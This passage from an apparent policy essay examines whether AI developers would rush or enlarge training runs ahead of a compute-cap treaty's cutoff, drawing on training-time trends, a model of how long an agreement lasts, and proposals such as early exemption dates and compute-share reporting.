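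Developers with more notice wouldn't necessarily start their last run much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and may reach nine months around 2027. A company told of a cutoff two years ahead would probably spend the first year acquiring chips and improving its methods, then begin its largest run in the second. It would need even less training time before the cutoff if the treaty let it finish the model afterward.

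### Whether developers would believe in a cap

Developers would also change their plans only if they expected a cap, and at the end of 2026 they have little reason to expect one. When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Companies themselves discuss other kinds of limits, such as a waiting period between models, which would not depend on how much compute a model used before some date. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

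Even a developer who expected a cap wouldn't know how large a training run to aim for. Of the four caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the loosest allows a thousand times as much compute as the strictest. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need an exemption under two of the caps but not under the other two.

An agreement might also collapse soon after it began. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stocks of chips keep growing. As the stocks grow, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond and closer monitoring becomes necessary. In the paper's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, both countries gain from cooperating for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means that they never cooperate. The calculation also assumes that both sides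 stop advancing during the pause, which they would not do if owners kept upgrading exempt models. Still, a developer who expected a cap to last a year and a half would value an exemption much less than one who expected it to last for decades.

Doubt about whether a cap will arrive weakens the incentive to train early but does not remove it. A company can sell access to a large new model with or without a cap, so preparing for a cap costs little, and a modest chance of one could be enough to persuade a company that was almost ready to train anyway. Doubt would also fade as governments moved towards signing. The danger is therefore greatest between a credible announcement and the cutoff. That period could be long, because Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages to the full restrictions.

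### Evidence and ways to prevent a rush

No developer is known to have brought forward or enlarged a training run to get ahead of an AI compute cap, and research on whether developers would do so is lacking. The 2026 papers on racing mostly study either a pause that has already begun or competition without a cap. Anthropic's decision to delay a run is some evidence against a rush, but no cutoff was pending, so it doesn't show what the company would do if one were.

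The closest warning comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which considers a temporary pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. One of the main pitfalls it lists is that companies might "frontload data generation for later usage". The post doesn't specify whether they would do this before or during the pause. Either would help the owner of a grandfathered model, who could then use a small allowance entirely for training on the stored data. For its longer-term limits on research compute, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to train on data kept from serving customers and not to buy text written by other companies' models. A treaty could apply the same terms to exempt models.

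A rush to train before the cutoff is plausible, since American utilities had begun to adjust before the Clean Air Act passed in 1970. AI developers' own figures may provide better evidence. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. If every large developer regularly reported such figures, a rush would appear as a rising share of compute going to training in the months before a cutoff.

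Governments could also leave developers less time to rush training before the cutoff. The AI Futures Project believes that the United States could order its own companies to slow frontier development with almost no preparation, whereas an international agreement would take longer. Lifland wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, before negotiations, partly to show China that the United States is serious. This would stop American companies from building up a stock of exempt models during the negotiations, though foreign developers still could.

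If a pause came too late or covered too few countries, the treaty could set an earlier date for the exemption than for the cap. Only models that existed when talks were announced would qualify, so developers would gain no exemption by starting a run afterwards. Inspectors would have to complete their register of existing models by that day, and the transparency stage that Scher and colleagues propose would be a natural time to do it. But people would already be using some of the models finished between the two dates, and anyone might have downloaded the open ones. Governments would then have to withdraw popular products or extend the exemption, and developers who expected an extension would again have a reason to rush to finish models before the cap.
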